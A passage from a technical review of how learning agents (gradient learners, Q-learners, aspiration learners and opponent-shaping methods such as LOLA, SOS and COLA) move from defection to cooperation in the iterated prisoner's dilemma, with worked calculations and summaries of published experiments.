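Agents move along the unforgiving line much faster as they become more reciprocal. The table shows the gradient for reciprocity when all agents are identical and forgiveness is held at 0.001. The last column gives roughly how many steps an agent with a learning rate of 0.2 needs to gain the next 0.1 of responsiveness or, in the last row, to reach the maximum.

| Responsiveness of every agent | Gradient for reciprocity | Cooperation rate | Steps |
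|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0004 | 0.25% | 720 |
| 0.7 | 0.0013 | 0.33% | 230 |
| 0.8 | 0.0042 | 0.5% | 65 |
| 0.9 | 0.021 | 1% | 10 |

The gradient grows 54-fold as responsiveness rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Reciprocators' payoffs depend increasingly on long runs of cooperation, which lengthen quickly as responsiveness approaches 1. Yet the cooperation rate rises by less than one percentage point over the same range. Someone watching only the rewards would see a sudden change at the end and miss the roughly 1,000 steps of steady movement before it.

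The simulated population mixed faster and slower learners, and all of them could become more forgiving. At step 4,500 the agents were still on the unforgiving line, with a growing group near tit-for-tat. By step 4,600 the agents at tit-for-tat had begun to forgive, and the faster learners elsewhere on the line were crossing the interior of the square towards them. The slower learners followed in wider arcs over about the next 150 steps. By step 5,800 every agent had reached the maximum reciprocity of 0.999.

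The gradient formula explains why the agents at tit-for-tat moved before any of the agents who always defected. In a population of 2,500 made up of only exact tit-for-tat players and defectors, about 20 tit-for-tat players are enough for them to start becoming more forgiving, because each gains so much from restarting cooperation with another.

When tit-for-tat players are more forgiving, fewer of them are needed before a defector gains by becoming more reciprocal. Tit-for-tat players with minimum forgiveness must make up a third of the population, but about 9% is enough if their forgiveness is 0.01. A more forgiving player cooperates with defectors more often, which gives the defectors more chances to gain by returning cooperation.

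### Why cooperation lasts

When all agents had reached maximum reciprocity, their average forgiveness was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The average continued to rise towards one half, the level at which responsiveness equals c/b. Near that level, some of the most forgiving agents began to exploit the others by lowering their own reciprocity. Most of the population responded by forgiving less, which made exploitation less profitable, and all but one of the exploiters returned to full reciprocity. The remaining exploiter still returned cooperation only 68% of the time at step 25,000.

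Wolfe and Plotkin proved that this process has only one possible resting point among fully reciprocal populations. If no agent gains by changing its forgiveness, every agent must have q = 1 − c/b − ε, which is 0.499 here. If forgiveness varied between agents, the less forgiving ones would give more weight to highly responsive co-players, so the gradient could not be zero for everyone.

The proof doesn't show that a population reaches the resting point. To estimate the long-run behaviour, Wolfe and Plotkin took a weighted sample of 125 agents from the final population, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran another 10 billion updates. The last exploiter became almost fully reciprocal, and the others settled at a forgiveness close to 0.499. The population was still approaching the resting point when the run ended.

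As in a pair, a small rise in forgiveness can undo cooperation. In one test, Wolfe and Plotkin raised the forgiveness of all 250 agents in a population by one millionth. The equal-rate population eventually headed for permanent defection. The unequal-rate population also moved away from cooperation at first, but its slow learners stayed highly reciprocal and the others later returned.

The proof that equal-rate populations can't recover applies when the learning rate is not too large and all agents move to the same new strategy, with responsiveness below c/b. In a broader test, Wolfe and Plotkin moved a random share of the agents by different amounts, up to 0.01, and in different directions. They ran 500 simulations for each condition. No agent returned to maximum reciprocity in any run with equal rates, while every agent did in every run with unequal rates. Learning rates therefore affect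 whether established cooperation recovers from a disturbance, even though they no longer affect the outcome once a population is in the unforgiving state.

### Population size and random noise

Larger populations had more predictable outcomes. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the ratio b/c and the spread of learning rates, and simulated 25 populations for each combination. With 10 agents, populations in the same condition often had different outcomes. With 1,000 agents, nearly all of them either cooperated or defected, and a sharp boundary separated the conditions leading to each result. This fits the earlier finding about reciprocity, since the distribution of random starting strategies varies less between larger populations.

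A higher b/c made cooperation more common, and a wider spread of learning rates allowed it at lower values of b/c. But at some low values, even a population split evenly between the slowest and fastest rates failed to cooperate.

Random noise can substitute for unequal learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each update in a population with equal learning rates, the population moved close to generous tit-for-tat. Noise of 0.05 had the same effect but left strategies more widely spread. Noise gives agents with the same learning rate different strategies, so some may have high reciprocity when the others need it.

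Isolated pairs did not benefit in the same way. Of 1,000 noisy pairs, 98.9% were cooperating in fewer than 5% of rounds by step 1,240. The remaining 1.1% had cooperated fairly often from the start and stayed close to full cooperation. A pair has no third agent who could preserve reciprocity while the other two defect.

This is not a clean comparison between pairs and populations, though, because the noise in the pairs was only 0.001 and their learning rate was 0.02. Stronger noise or a longer run might have changed the result.

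### Learning from one partner at a time

Cooperation can also emerge in a population without added noise when all learners have the same learning rate. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) studied 1,000 naive learners with a rate of 0.001. At each step, the learners formed random pairs, played a repeated game averaging 10,000 rounds and took one gradient step against their current partner. They then carried their new strategies into games with new partners.

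The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the agents had memory-one policies. When the same partners stayed together throughout, the average payoff ended slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When partners changed at every step, the average fell, then rose unevenly to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. This took about 100,000 steps when starting probabilities were concentrated near 0 and 1, and about a million when they were evenly spread. The result also held for agents that tried small random changes and kept those that improved their payoff.

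The path resembles the one in the later study. In a simpler version with reactive strategies, by step 400 most agents had moved towards always defecting, but some remained near tit-for-tat. After 3,000 steps, these agents were drawing others away from defection. By step 10,000, the population consisted mostly of agents that returned cooperation and forgave some defections.

It is less clear why equal learning rates led to cooperation here and to defection in the later study. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the earlier result to the brief encounters. But McAvoy and colleagues also found cooperation in an infinite population whose strategies followed the average of the gradient steps, so random differences between partners can't be the whole explanation.

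The payoffs probably matter. When an agent and its co-player nearly always defect, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating once. If the co-player returns the cooperation, the agent gains 4. Cooperation therefore benefits the agent when the co-player's responsiveness exceeds one quarter, compared with one half in Wolfe and Plotkin's game.

The two models also handle the limits on p and q differently. McAvoy and colleagues apply the limits after each encounter, so an agent with no forgiveness can't become less forgiving when it meets a defector, but it becomes more forgiving when it meets a sufficiently responsive partner. In the later model, agents average over all co-players before the limits apply, so the defectors' negative contributions can cancel the positive ones. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

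Agents also had to change partners often enough. When McAvoy and colleagues divided the 1,000 agents into small groups and formed random pairs only within each group, groups slightly larger than two did not reliably reach the best payoff. The researchers found no simple minimum group size.

In a version of the game where taking turns exploiting each other gave higher payoffs than mutual cooperation, large groups learned to alternate. Changing partners did not help in every game. In battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff and mixed populations did worse.

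### Preserving diversity and renewing it

Both kinds of learning population depend on diversity at the start. McAvoy and colleagues note that changing partners would not help if every agent began by defecting in every round. Slow learners can't create high reciprocity either, since they only preserve what is already there.

In populations that learn by imitation, mutation can supply missing strategies, but cooperation may not last. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found that populations with three strategies available cycled from always defect to tit-for-tat, to always cooperate, and back to always defect.

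*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) explains a similar cycle among imitators who could always defect, always cooperate or play generous tit-for-tat. Once defectors have disappeared, always cooperating earns as much as generous tit-for-tat, so it can spread by chance and leave the population easy for defectors to exploit.

More frequent mutation broke this cycle. With 100 players and a cost of 0.7 times the benefit, cooperation reached about 90% when players adopted a random strategy in roughly 3% to 6% of updates. At rates of 0.4% or less, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time. Frequent mutation kept introducing generous players into defecting populations, until there were enough of them to do well. It also kept a few defectors in cooperative populations, which gave generous tit-for-tat an advantage over always cooperating.

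## Q-learners that move from defection to win-stay, lose-shift

Two Q-learners can move out of mutual defection without changing partners or modelling each other. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The estimates can drift for a long time without affecting play, but when one overtakes the other, the agent switches its usual action in the next round.

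### The value table

Like the critic in an actor-critic learner, a Q-learner keeps a table of value estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward it expects from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best-looking action from then on. With one round of memory, the table has eight entries. The learner mostly takes the greedy action, the one with the higher value in the current situation. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it takes the other one. After each round it corrects the entry it has just used:

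new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × (highest value in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

With a learning rate α of 0.1, each update moves the entry a tenth of the way towards the value estimated from the latest round. The co-player affects the update only through the rewards and situations that its moves help to produce.

A Q-learner's behavior in a given situation depends only on which action it values more, whereas an actor-critic learner has a separate policy that it adjusts gradually. If a Q-learner values defecting at 6 and its value for cooperating rises from 5.99 to 6.01, it switches from almost always defecting in that situation to almost always cooperating.

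### Which policies can last

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who share one Q-table, each reading it from its own side. In the main example, each player gets 3.6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.8 and the cooperator 1.8. This is a donation game with b = 1.8 and c = 0.2, with 2 points added to every payoff.

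If both players follow the same policy and rarely explore, only three policies remain greedy under the Q-values they generate, and tit-for-tat is not one of them. The three are always defect, grim trigger (here, cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round), and win-stay, lose-shift.

Win-stay, lose-shift also needs a high enough discount factor:

γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

A player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains T − R immediately, then loses R − P in the next round, when both defect, before cooperation resumes. Defecting is unprofitable if the discount factor exceeds the ratio of this gain to this loss. In this game the ratio is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, well below the discount factor of 0.6 that Bertrand and colleagues used. For all three payoff tables at the start of this report, the ratio is exactly 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Win-stay, lose-shift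 can therefore last among these learners only when the gain from defecting is smaller than the loss from a round of mutual defection. In a donation game, this means the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

### A provable route out of defection

The first theorem covers learners that never explore (ε = 0). They start with defection as the greedy action in every situation, and the last outcome was DD. They are certain to reach win-stay, lose-shift if the starting values meet these conditions, where L = (P + γR)/(1 − γ²):

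| Condition | In this game | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C) > P/(1 − γ) | Above 5 | Cooperation can overtake defection after DD |
| Q(DD, C) < L < Q(CC, C) | Below and above 6.5 | Cooperation can overtake defection after CC |
| Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C) | Same | The first switch holds until the second happens |
| Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ) | Below 9 | The value of mutual cooperation rises with use |

Permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so a starting value above 5 for cooperating after DD is optimistic. The players keep defecting at first, and their estimated value of defecting falls towards 5 until it drops below the untested value of cooperating.

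Suppose the table starts with Q(DD, D) = 7, Q(DD, C) = 6, Q(CC, D) = 8 and Q(CC, C) = 7.5. While both players defect, only Q(DD, D) changes, and its distance from 5 shrinks by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ) = 0.96 per round. The first switch comes when that distance falls from 2 to below 1:

t = ln(2/1) / −ln(0.96) = 16.98, so after 17 rounds

The players now cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, a policy called lose-shift, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after CC falls towards L, and six rounds later it is below the value of cooperating.

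| Rounds | Policy | Main changes in the table | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Always defect | Q(DD, D) falls from 7 to just under 6 | 2 |
| 18–23 | Lose-shift | Q(CC, D) falls from 8 to 7.42; Q(DD, C) rises from 6 to 6.61 | 3.6 and 2 in turn |
| 24 onwards | Win-stay, lose-shift | Q(CC, C) rises from 7.5 towards 9 | 3.6 |

The reward stays at exactly 2 for 17 rounds, while the gap between the two Q-values after mutual defection (DD) shrinks from 1 to 0. Anyone who could read the Q-table could calculate in advance when the switch would happen.

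The waiting time depends on the starting values and the learning rate. If Q(DD, C) had started at 5.01 instead of 6, the first switch would have taken 130 rounds, and at 5 or below it would never have happened. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the original starting values, it would have taken 173 rounds. If Q(CC, C) had started below 6.5, the players would have kept alternating forever.

These conditions are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary. Bertrand and colleagues suggest setting the starting values by first letting the learners play at random. In this game, random play gives defection a value of 7.25 and cooperation a value of 7.05 in every situation, which violates the second and third conditions. Applying the update rule from these values still leads to win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds.

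### What the shared table leaves out

Without exploration, two players who share a table and start from DD always make the same move as each other. They never reach CD or DC, so the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited never affect the table's values. In effect, a single learner chooses for both players between mutual defection, which pays 2, and mutual cooperation, which pays 3.6. The first theorem therefore shows how learned values can lead two players to stop defecting, but it leaves out the temptation to exploit the other player that makes the game a dilemma.

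Exploration brings that temptation back. The second theorem keeps the conditions on starting values and requires ε to be small enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable. The learning rate must also satisfy α ≤ C × log(1/ε)/log(1/δ), where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learners reach a cooperative policy in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Cooperative policies here include lose-shift, although players who follow it cooperate only every other round.

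In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds per setting, lower learning and exploration rates made cooperation more likely. No run cooperated at an exploration rate (ε) of 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues say that win-stay, lose-shift is unstable at that rate, but their equations give a limit of about 0.26 for these payoffs. The learners apparently failed to reach or keep the policy even though it was still stable.

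Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the table with a small neural network. They trained it against a random player and then against itself, while lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.01. In five runs, the network moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift by a different path. It began to cooperate after CD, then after DD, then after CC. It went back to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000.

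### Stochastic collusion

In an older model by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, cooperation begins with a lucky sequence of moves. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated and extended the model. Each player has a fixed aspiration level and adjusts only its probability of cooperating. A payoff above the aspiration level makes the player more likely to repeat its last action, and a payoff below it makes repetition less likely.

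The main example uses payoffs T, R, P and S of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration of 2. Dividing each payoff's distance from 2 by the largest such distance gives stimuli of +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1. The probability of the action just taken then changes as follows:

- After a satisfying payoff, it rises by (1 − probability) × learning rate × stimulus.
- After a disappointing payoff, it falls by probability × learning rate × size of the stimulus.

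Two payoff-gradient learners with one parameter each always end up defecting. The players here can do better because mutual defection disappoints both and mutual cooperation satisfies both. On average, though, the updates pull each player towards cooperating 37% of the time, and at that rate both cooperate in only about 14% of rounds.

Two players who each have a 37% chance of cooperating need a run of joint cooperation to escape that state. With a learning rate of 0.5, each round of joint cooperation closes a quarter of the remaining distance to certain cooperation, so seven in a row raise each player's chance of cooperating above 90%. The probability of such a run is about 1 in 320. Once both players reach 90%, there is a 44% chance that neither ever defects again.

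Even when both players' probabilities of cooperating reach 90%, they move back towards 37% on average. Another round of joint cooperation is the most likely outcome, but it raises both probabilities only to 92.5%, while a single defection by either player lowers them to 45%. Without errors, every pair still ends up cooperating permanently, because pairs that fall back can try again.

How long pairs take to learn to cooperate depends heavily on the learning rate. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each of two rates. At a rate of 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At 1/16, their probability of cooperating still clustered around 37% after more than two million rounds. Raising it to 90% in a single run at that rate would take 58 consecutive rounds of joint cooperation, which has a probability below one in a billion billion.

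Flache and Macy (2002) found that a second standard model of reinforcement learning also predicts this lucky walk into lasting cooperation, which they called stochastic collusion. But this cooperation is fragile. When Izquierdo and colleagues made players choose the wrong action 0.1% of the time, pairs repeatedly fell out of cooperation, and slower learners took longer to return to it. When players' aspiration was 0.5, mutual defection also satisfied them, and it withstood errors better than cooperation did. In Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient populations, by contrast, noise in the updates helped cooperation emerge.

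### Fluctuations from finite samples

The players in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* each have their own table, which removes the main restriction of the collusion theorem. They learn by Expected SARSA, which is like Q-learning but uses the average value of the next situation under the current policy instead of the highest value. Barfuss and Meylahn tested two games with R = 1 and P = 0, one with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 and the other with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

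The first experiments removed all sampling error by giving each learner exact averages. From 250 random starting Q-tables, at most 40% to 50% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and only if the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. If each update replaced the old value entirely (α = 1), the share was at most 1.6%.

In the next simulations, the players learned from finite batches of rounds. Each pair played 2,048 or 4,096 rounds with fixed policies, updated its Q-values from those rounds, and then played again. With a learning rate of 0.3, more than 80% of 1,000 pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift. This took on the order of 100,000 rounds, or a few dozen updates. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds.

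Sampling errors can reverse the order of two close values and so move a pair of learners to a different policy. The share of pairs playing always defect or grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share playing win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that such errors are less likely to move pairs away from win-stay, lose-shift, but they have no formal theory of the fluctuations. Smaller, noisier batches did not consistently produce more cooperation. High exploration led to little cooperation, and very low exploration slowed learning.

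### Fast states and slow values

Chance matters much less when the learning rate is very small. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen analysed Q-learners that play their neighbours on a network. Each pair's game switches between a prosperous and a degraded state, as in the actor-critic study, but here the switching is partly random. The agents see the state of the game but not each other's last moves.

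The game states change much faster than the agents' Q-values. In a simulation of 100 agents with a learning rate of 0.001, the share of games in each state settled within about one time step, long before the policies had changed noticeably. The agents therefore learn as if the mix of states were always at equilibrium for their current policies.

The same separation explains why the paths are almost deterministic. In each update, the average change is proportional to α, and the variance of the random part is proportional to α². Over the roughly 1/α rounds that learning takes, the average changes add up to order 1, while the random parts add up to only about √α, or 0.03 here. Ten simulation runs were nearly identical, and the theory matched them well at learning rates up to about 0.001.

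The agents learned to cooperate in both states when the benefit was 5 in the prosperous state and 1.2 in the degraded state, with a cost of 0.5. They did not learn to cooperate when the benefit was 1.2 in both states. Cooperation thus depended on the loss of future benefits after a defection, as it did for the actor-critic learners.

### How much transition times should vary

These models make different predictions about repeated runs that start from the same parameters. None of the papers reports a full distribution of transition times, so the last column is partly inferred from the models' mechanisms.

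| Learners | Effect of halving the learning rate | Spread of transition times |
|---|---|---|
| Two Q-learners, one table, no exploration | Doubles the wait | None |
| Aspiration learners | Roughly squares the odds against a lucky run | About as large as the average wait, if learning is slow |
| Independent learners with finite batches | Usually lengthens the wait, with no simple rule | Probably wide |
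| Network Q-learners with very small steps | Doubles the wait | Almost none |

The second row assumes that slow aspiration learners stay near 37%, with about the same small chance of escape in every round. If so, their parameters would show no sign of an escape until the lucky run had begun. The third row is less certain because Barfuss and Meylahn also varied the starting tables. Their smooth curves show the share of pairs at each policy, so individual pairs could still change suddenly.

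Repeating training from the same saved Q-table with different random choices can help identify what caused the transition. If the runs make the transition at nearly the same time, the cause is probably a steady drift in the Q-values. If the times vary widely, the cause is probably chance.

### When exploration destroys cooperation

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that heavy exploration during training can prevent cooperation in games where agents cooperate if they explore less. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, and all the agents shared one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each move. Each agent saw its own last move and those of its four neighbours, then played the same move against all four.

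Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D, so D measures how harsh the dilemma is. The agents choose actions by softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities, and a temperature controls how random the choices are. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature steadily over 95,000 training steps and measured exploration by B, the average temperature over the first half of training. They then turned learning off, set the temperature to 0.1 and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps, averaging over 30 runs.

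Cooperation fell as either B or D rose. At D = 0.25, cooperation was relatively high for B up to about 0.2 and then declined steadily. For each level of exploration, Weng and Lee looked for the largest D between 0.10 and 0.40 at which the cooperation rate stayed above 0.55. This value fell continuously as exploration increased. The 0.55 threshold is not very demanding, since agents that valued both actions equally would cooperate half the time.

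The network converged and its values stayed bounded, but the average gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as B increased. The decline persisted in larger populations and with different network sizes, memory sizes, discount factors and optimisers.

Weng and Lee blame the combination of the shared network and the agents' limited information. Every agent's exploratory moves enter the same training data, and the same observation can mean different things at different times. An agent that sees four neighbours cooperate may be facing reliable partners at one stage of training and defectors making random moves at another, but the network must assign both cases the same values.

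Two experiments test this explanation. In the first, Weng and Lee gave the network the current temperature and a measure of training progress as extra inputs. With both inputs, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased instead of falling. Either input alone helped only at some levels of exploration, and the temperature alone reduced cooperation at high levels. This is good evidence that missing information contributes to the collapse.

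The evidence that sharing harms cooperation is weaker. In the second experiment, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. As exploration increased, the largest D that still allowed cooperation fell at first, then partly recovered at high exploration. However, the grouped agents cooperated so little that Weng and Lee had to lower the criterion for cooperation from 0.55 to 0.15. Sharing also can't be harmful in every setting, since the two players in the collusion theorem share all their values. Weng and Lee did not run the more direct test of giving each of the 900 agents its own network.

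## LOLA: learners that differentiate through the other's next update

A pair of gradient learners can move from random play to tit-for-tat if each one accounts for how its own policy affects the co-player's next update. Foerster and colleagues built this into a rule called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. In their experiments, most pairs of LOLA learners learned to play tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners defected.

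### The extra term in the update

Whereas a naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the co-player's next step. The rule treats the co-player as naive, so the anticipated step is:

Δθ₂ = η × ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ means the gradient with respect to θ₂. The look-ahead rate η is the learning rate that agent 1 attributes to its co-player, which may differ from the real one. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives:

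V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

Agent 1 then differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. Both factors in the last term depend on θ₁, so the term contributes two parts to the derivative. One part, anticipation, adjusts agent 1's step to the policy that the co-player is about to have. Foerster and colleagues dropped it. The other part, shaping, reflects the fact that changing θ₁ changes the co-player's step. The LOLA update, with learning rate δ, is therefore:

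new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ × [∇₁V₁ + η × (∇₂V₁ · ∇₁∇₂V₂)]

The first term in the brackets is the naive gradient. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in each of the co-player's parameters, and the matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much changing each of agent 1's parameters would alter the co-player's gradient. Their product is large for the parameters of agent 1 that steer the co-player's learning toward updates that benefit agent 1.

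### Why this leads to tit-for-tat

In the donation game, agent 1 gains if the co-player cooperates more, but the co-player learns to do so only if agent 1's responsiveness exceeds c/b. Unlike the naive gradient, the shaping term accounts for this and pushes agent 1 to become more responsive by cooperating more after the co-player cooperates and less after it defects. Cooperating more in every situation would give the co-player no reason to change.

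The size of the effect is easy to calculate when both players start by cooperating with probability one half in every situation. The table uses the payoffs and discount factor from Foerster and colleagues. The parameters are the log-odds of cooperating, written z for the actor-critic learners.

| Probability of cooperating | Naive gradient | Shaping term, η = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first move | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
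| After CC or DC (the co-player cooperated) | −1.50 | +4.35 | +2.85 |
| After CD or DD (the co-player defected) | −1.50 | −4.35 | −5.85 |

The naive gradient lowers all five probabilities. The shaping term raises the two that reward cooperation and lowers the two that punish defection, by the same amount. If η is below about 0.34, the naive gradient outweighs the shaping term and all five probabilities fall.

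With both rates at 1, a single update brings both players close to tit-for-tat. The probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.94 after the co-player cooperates and falls to 0.003 after it defects. The probability of opening with cooperation falls to 0.44. Because both players now rarely cooperate after a defection, their average reward drops from −1.5 to about −1.8 per round. But each faces a co-player with a responsiveness of 0.94, and in this game opening with cooperation raises a player's own reward once the co-player's responsiveness exceeds 0.52, so the probability of opening with cooperation starts to rise.

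Smaller steps produce the same dip more gradually. Suppose two identical LOLA learners with reactive strategies play the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, starting at (0.5, 0.5) with η = 1 and using the probabilities themselves as parameters. When their responsiveness reaches the threshold of one half, they are at about (0.69, 0.19) and their cooperation rate has fallen from 50% to about 38%. An observer who saw only their rewards would suspect that they were learning to defect.

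### What happened in the experiments

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind of learner. Some learners computed exact gradients from the payoff formula, and others estimated them from batches of 4,000 sampled matches.

| Learners | Tit-for-tat | Mean reward per round | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 |
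| Naive, sampled play | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, sampled play | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 |

The rewards are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat percentages. Full cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection earns −2, so if a fifth of naive pairs had really settled on cooperative tit-for-tat and the rest had defected, their average would have been about −1.8. If the remaining 19% of exact LOLA learners had defected, their average would have been about −1.19, so some must have cooperated without meeting the criterion for tit-for-tat.

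Foerster and colleagues plotted the five probabilities only at the end of training. By then, naive learners were unlikely to cooperate in any situation, while most LOLA learners cooperated on the first move and then copied the co-player's previous move. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that earlier in training, starting from nearly random policies and with a large enough look-ahead rate, LOLA always moved towards a policy of cooperating only if the co-player had just cooperated. This agrees with the calculation for the first step.

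LOLA also benefits an agent whose co-player doesn't use it. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with a naive one, the LOLA learner earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Two naive learners earned −1.99 each, and two LOLA learners earned −1.04 each. An agent therefore does better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two its co-player uses. The naive learner in the mixed pair earned less than its co-player but more than it would have against another naive learner. LOLA's advantage over naive learners can turn into exploitation when LOLA agents look many steps ahead. These agents learn to extort naive learners and, when paired, try to extort each other.

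Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents with recurrent neural networks picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners collected coins indiscriminately. The LOLA agents' rate was about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its moves.

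Zhao and colleagues report that these results are impossible to reproduce because of bugs in the original code, including one that always resolved ties in favour of the red agent. In their corrected version, LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin. But Zhao and colleagues also used a different network, shorter matches and a later method for estimating LOLA's gradients, so the bugs may not explain the whole difference in results.

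### Pushed away from equilibrium

The shaping term can also move agents away from an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its own policy alone. The co-player's gradient for its own payoff is zero there, but agent 1 may still benefit if the co-player changes its policy. The shaping term is then nonzero, and agent 1 keeps updating its policy.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrated this with two people on a tandem bicycle who face in opposite directions. They choose how hard to pedal, x and y, and their payoffs are:

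V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Naive learners stop when x + y = 1, where their payoffs add up to zero. At that point, agent 1 can't gain by changing x alone, but it would gain if y fell. Raising x makes the co-player want to lower y, so agent 1's shaping term pushes x up. The co-player's shaping term pushes y up for the same reason. With a learning rate of 0.1, two LOLA agents end up at x + y = 4/3, with an average payoff of −4/9 each. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if the other will give way.

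LookAhead solves this problem by dropping the shaping term and keeping the anticipation term. It stays at every fixed point, where all naive gradients are zero. But LookAhead learners mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because anticipation changes the gradient too little. For the random starting policies in the earlier table, with η = 1, it adds only 1.09 to the naive gradient of −1.50 for cooperating after the co-player cooperates.

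Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, starts with the LookAhead step and adds the shaping step multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1. Letcher and colleagues recalculate p at every update, using the smaller of two limits:

- If shaping points against the LookAhead step, p is small enough that the combined step still makes some progress in the LookAhead direction. Otherwise this limit is 1.
- If the length of the naive gradient is below a chosen threshold, p is at most the square of that length, so shaping fades out near a fixed point. Otherwise this limit is also 1.

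Letcher and colleagues proved that, for small enough learning rates, SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one, and that it can converge only to fixed points. These theorems do not establish which fixed point a pair will reach. The evidence for cooperation comes from 300 training runs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where SOS produced mostly tit-for-tat and almost the same rewards as LOLA. In the tandem game, SOS learners reached the correct equilibria and averaged zero.

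SOS is more stable than LOLA, but an individual agent can still do better by using LOLA. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, paired the two methods in the tandem game and found that a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but LOLA was the better choice against either method, so choosing between them was itself a prisoner's dilemma.

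### Two agents that both try to shape

LOLA treats the co-player as a naive learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. One remedy is to add another level, so that each agent anticipates a LOLA step instead of a naive one. When Foerster and colleagues paired this second-order version with ordinary LOLA, the two agents earned −1.17 and −1.14, both less than two ordinary LOLA learners earned. Further levels can also make the updates diverge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the largest term in the update doubles with each level.

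Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, looked for a pair of update rules that correctly anticipate each other. If f₁ and f₂ are the two agents' steps, they must satisfy:

f₁ = α × ∇₁[V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)] and f₂ = α × ∇₂[V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)]

Here α is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate. Each f is a function of both agents' parameters, so the derivative includes the effect of one agent's policy on the other's step. COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, represents f₁ and f₂ with neural networks. Willi and colleagues trained these networks on randomly chosen pairs of policies to make the two sides of each equation as close as possible, then used the trained networks to update the agents.

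Researchers had suspected that LOLA leaves fixed points because it models its co-player incorrectly. Willi and colleagues showed that correcting this mistake does not solve the problem. In the tandem game with α = 1, they found a pair of rules that satisfy both equations exactly, so each agent anticipates the other perfectly, but that still fail to preserve any of the stable fixed points.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the look-ahead rate mattered more than consistency. At a rate of 0.03, every method ended in mutual defection. The first-step calculation predicts this, assuming the same payoffs, because shaping then adds only 0.13 to a naive gradient of −1.50. At a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat with close to the best total payoff, although its networks satisfied the consistency equations less closely than in the other games. Higher-order LOLA diverged at that rate.

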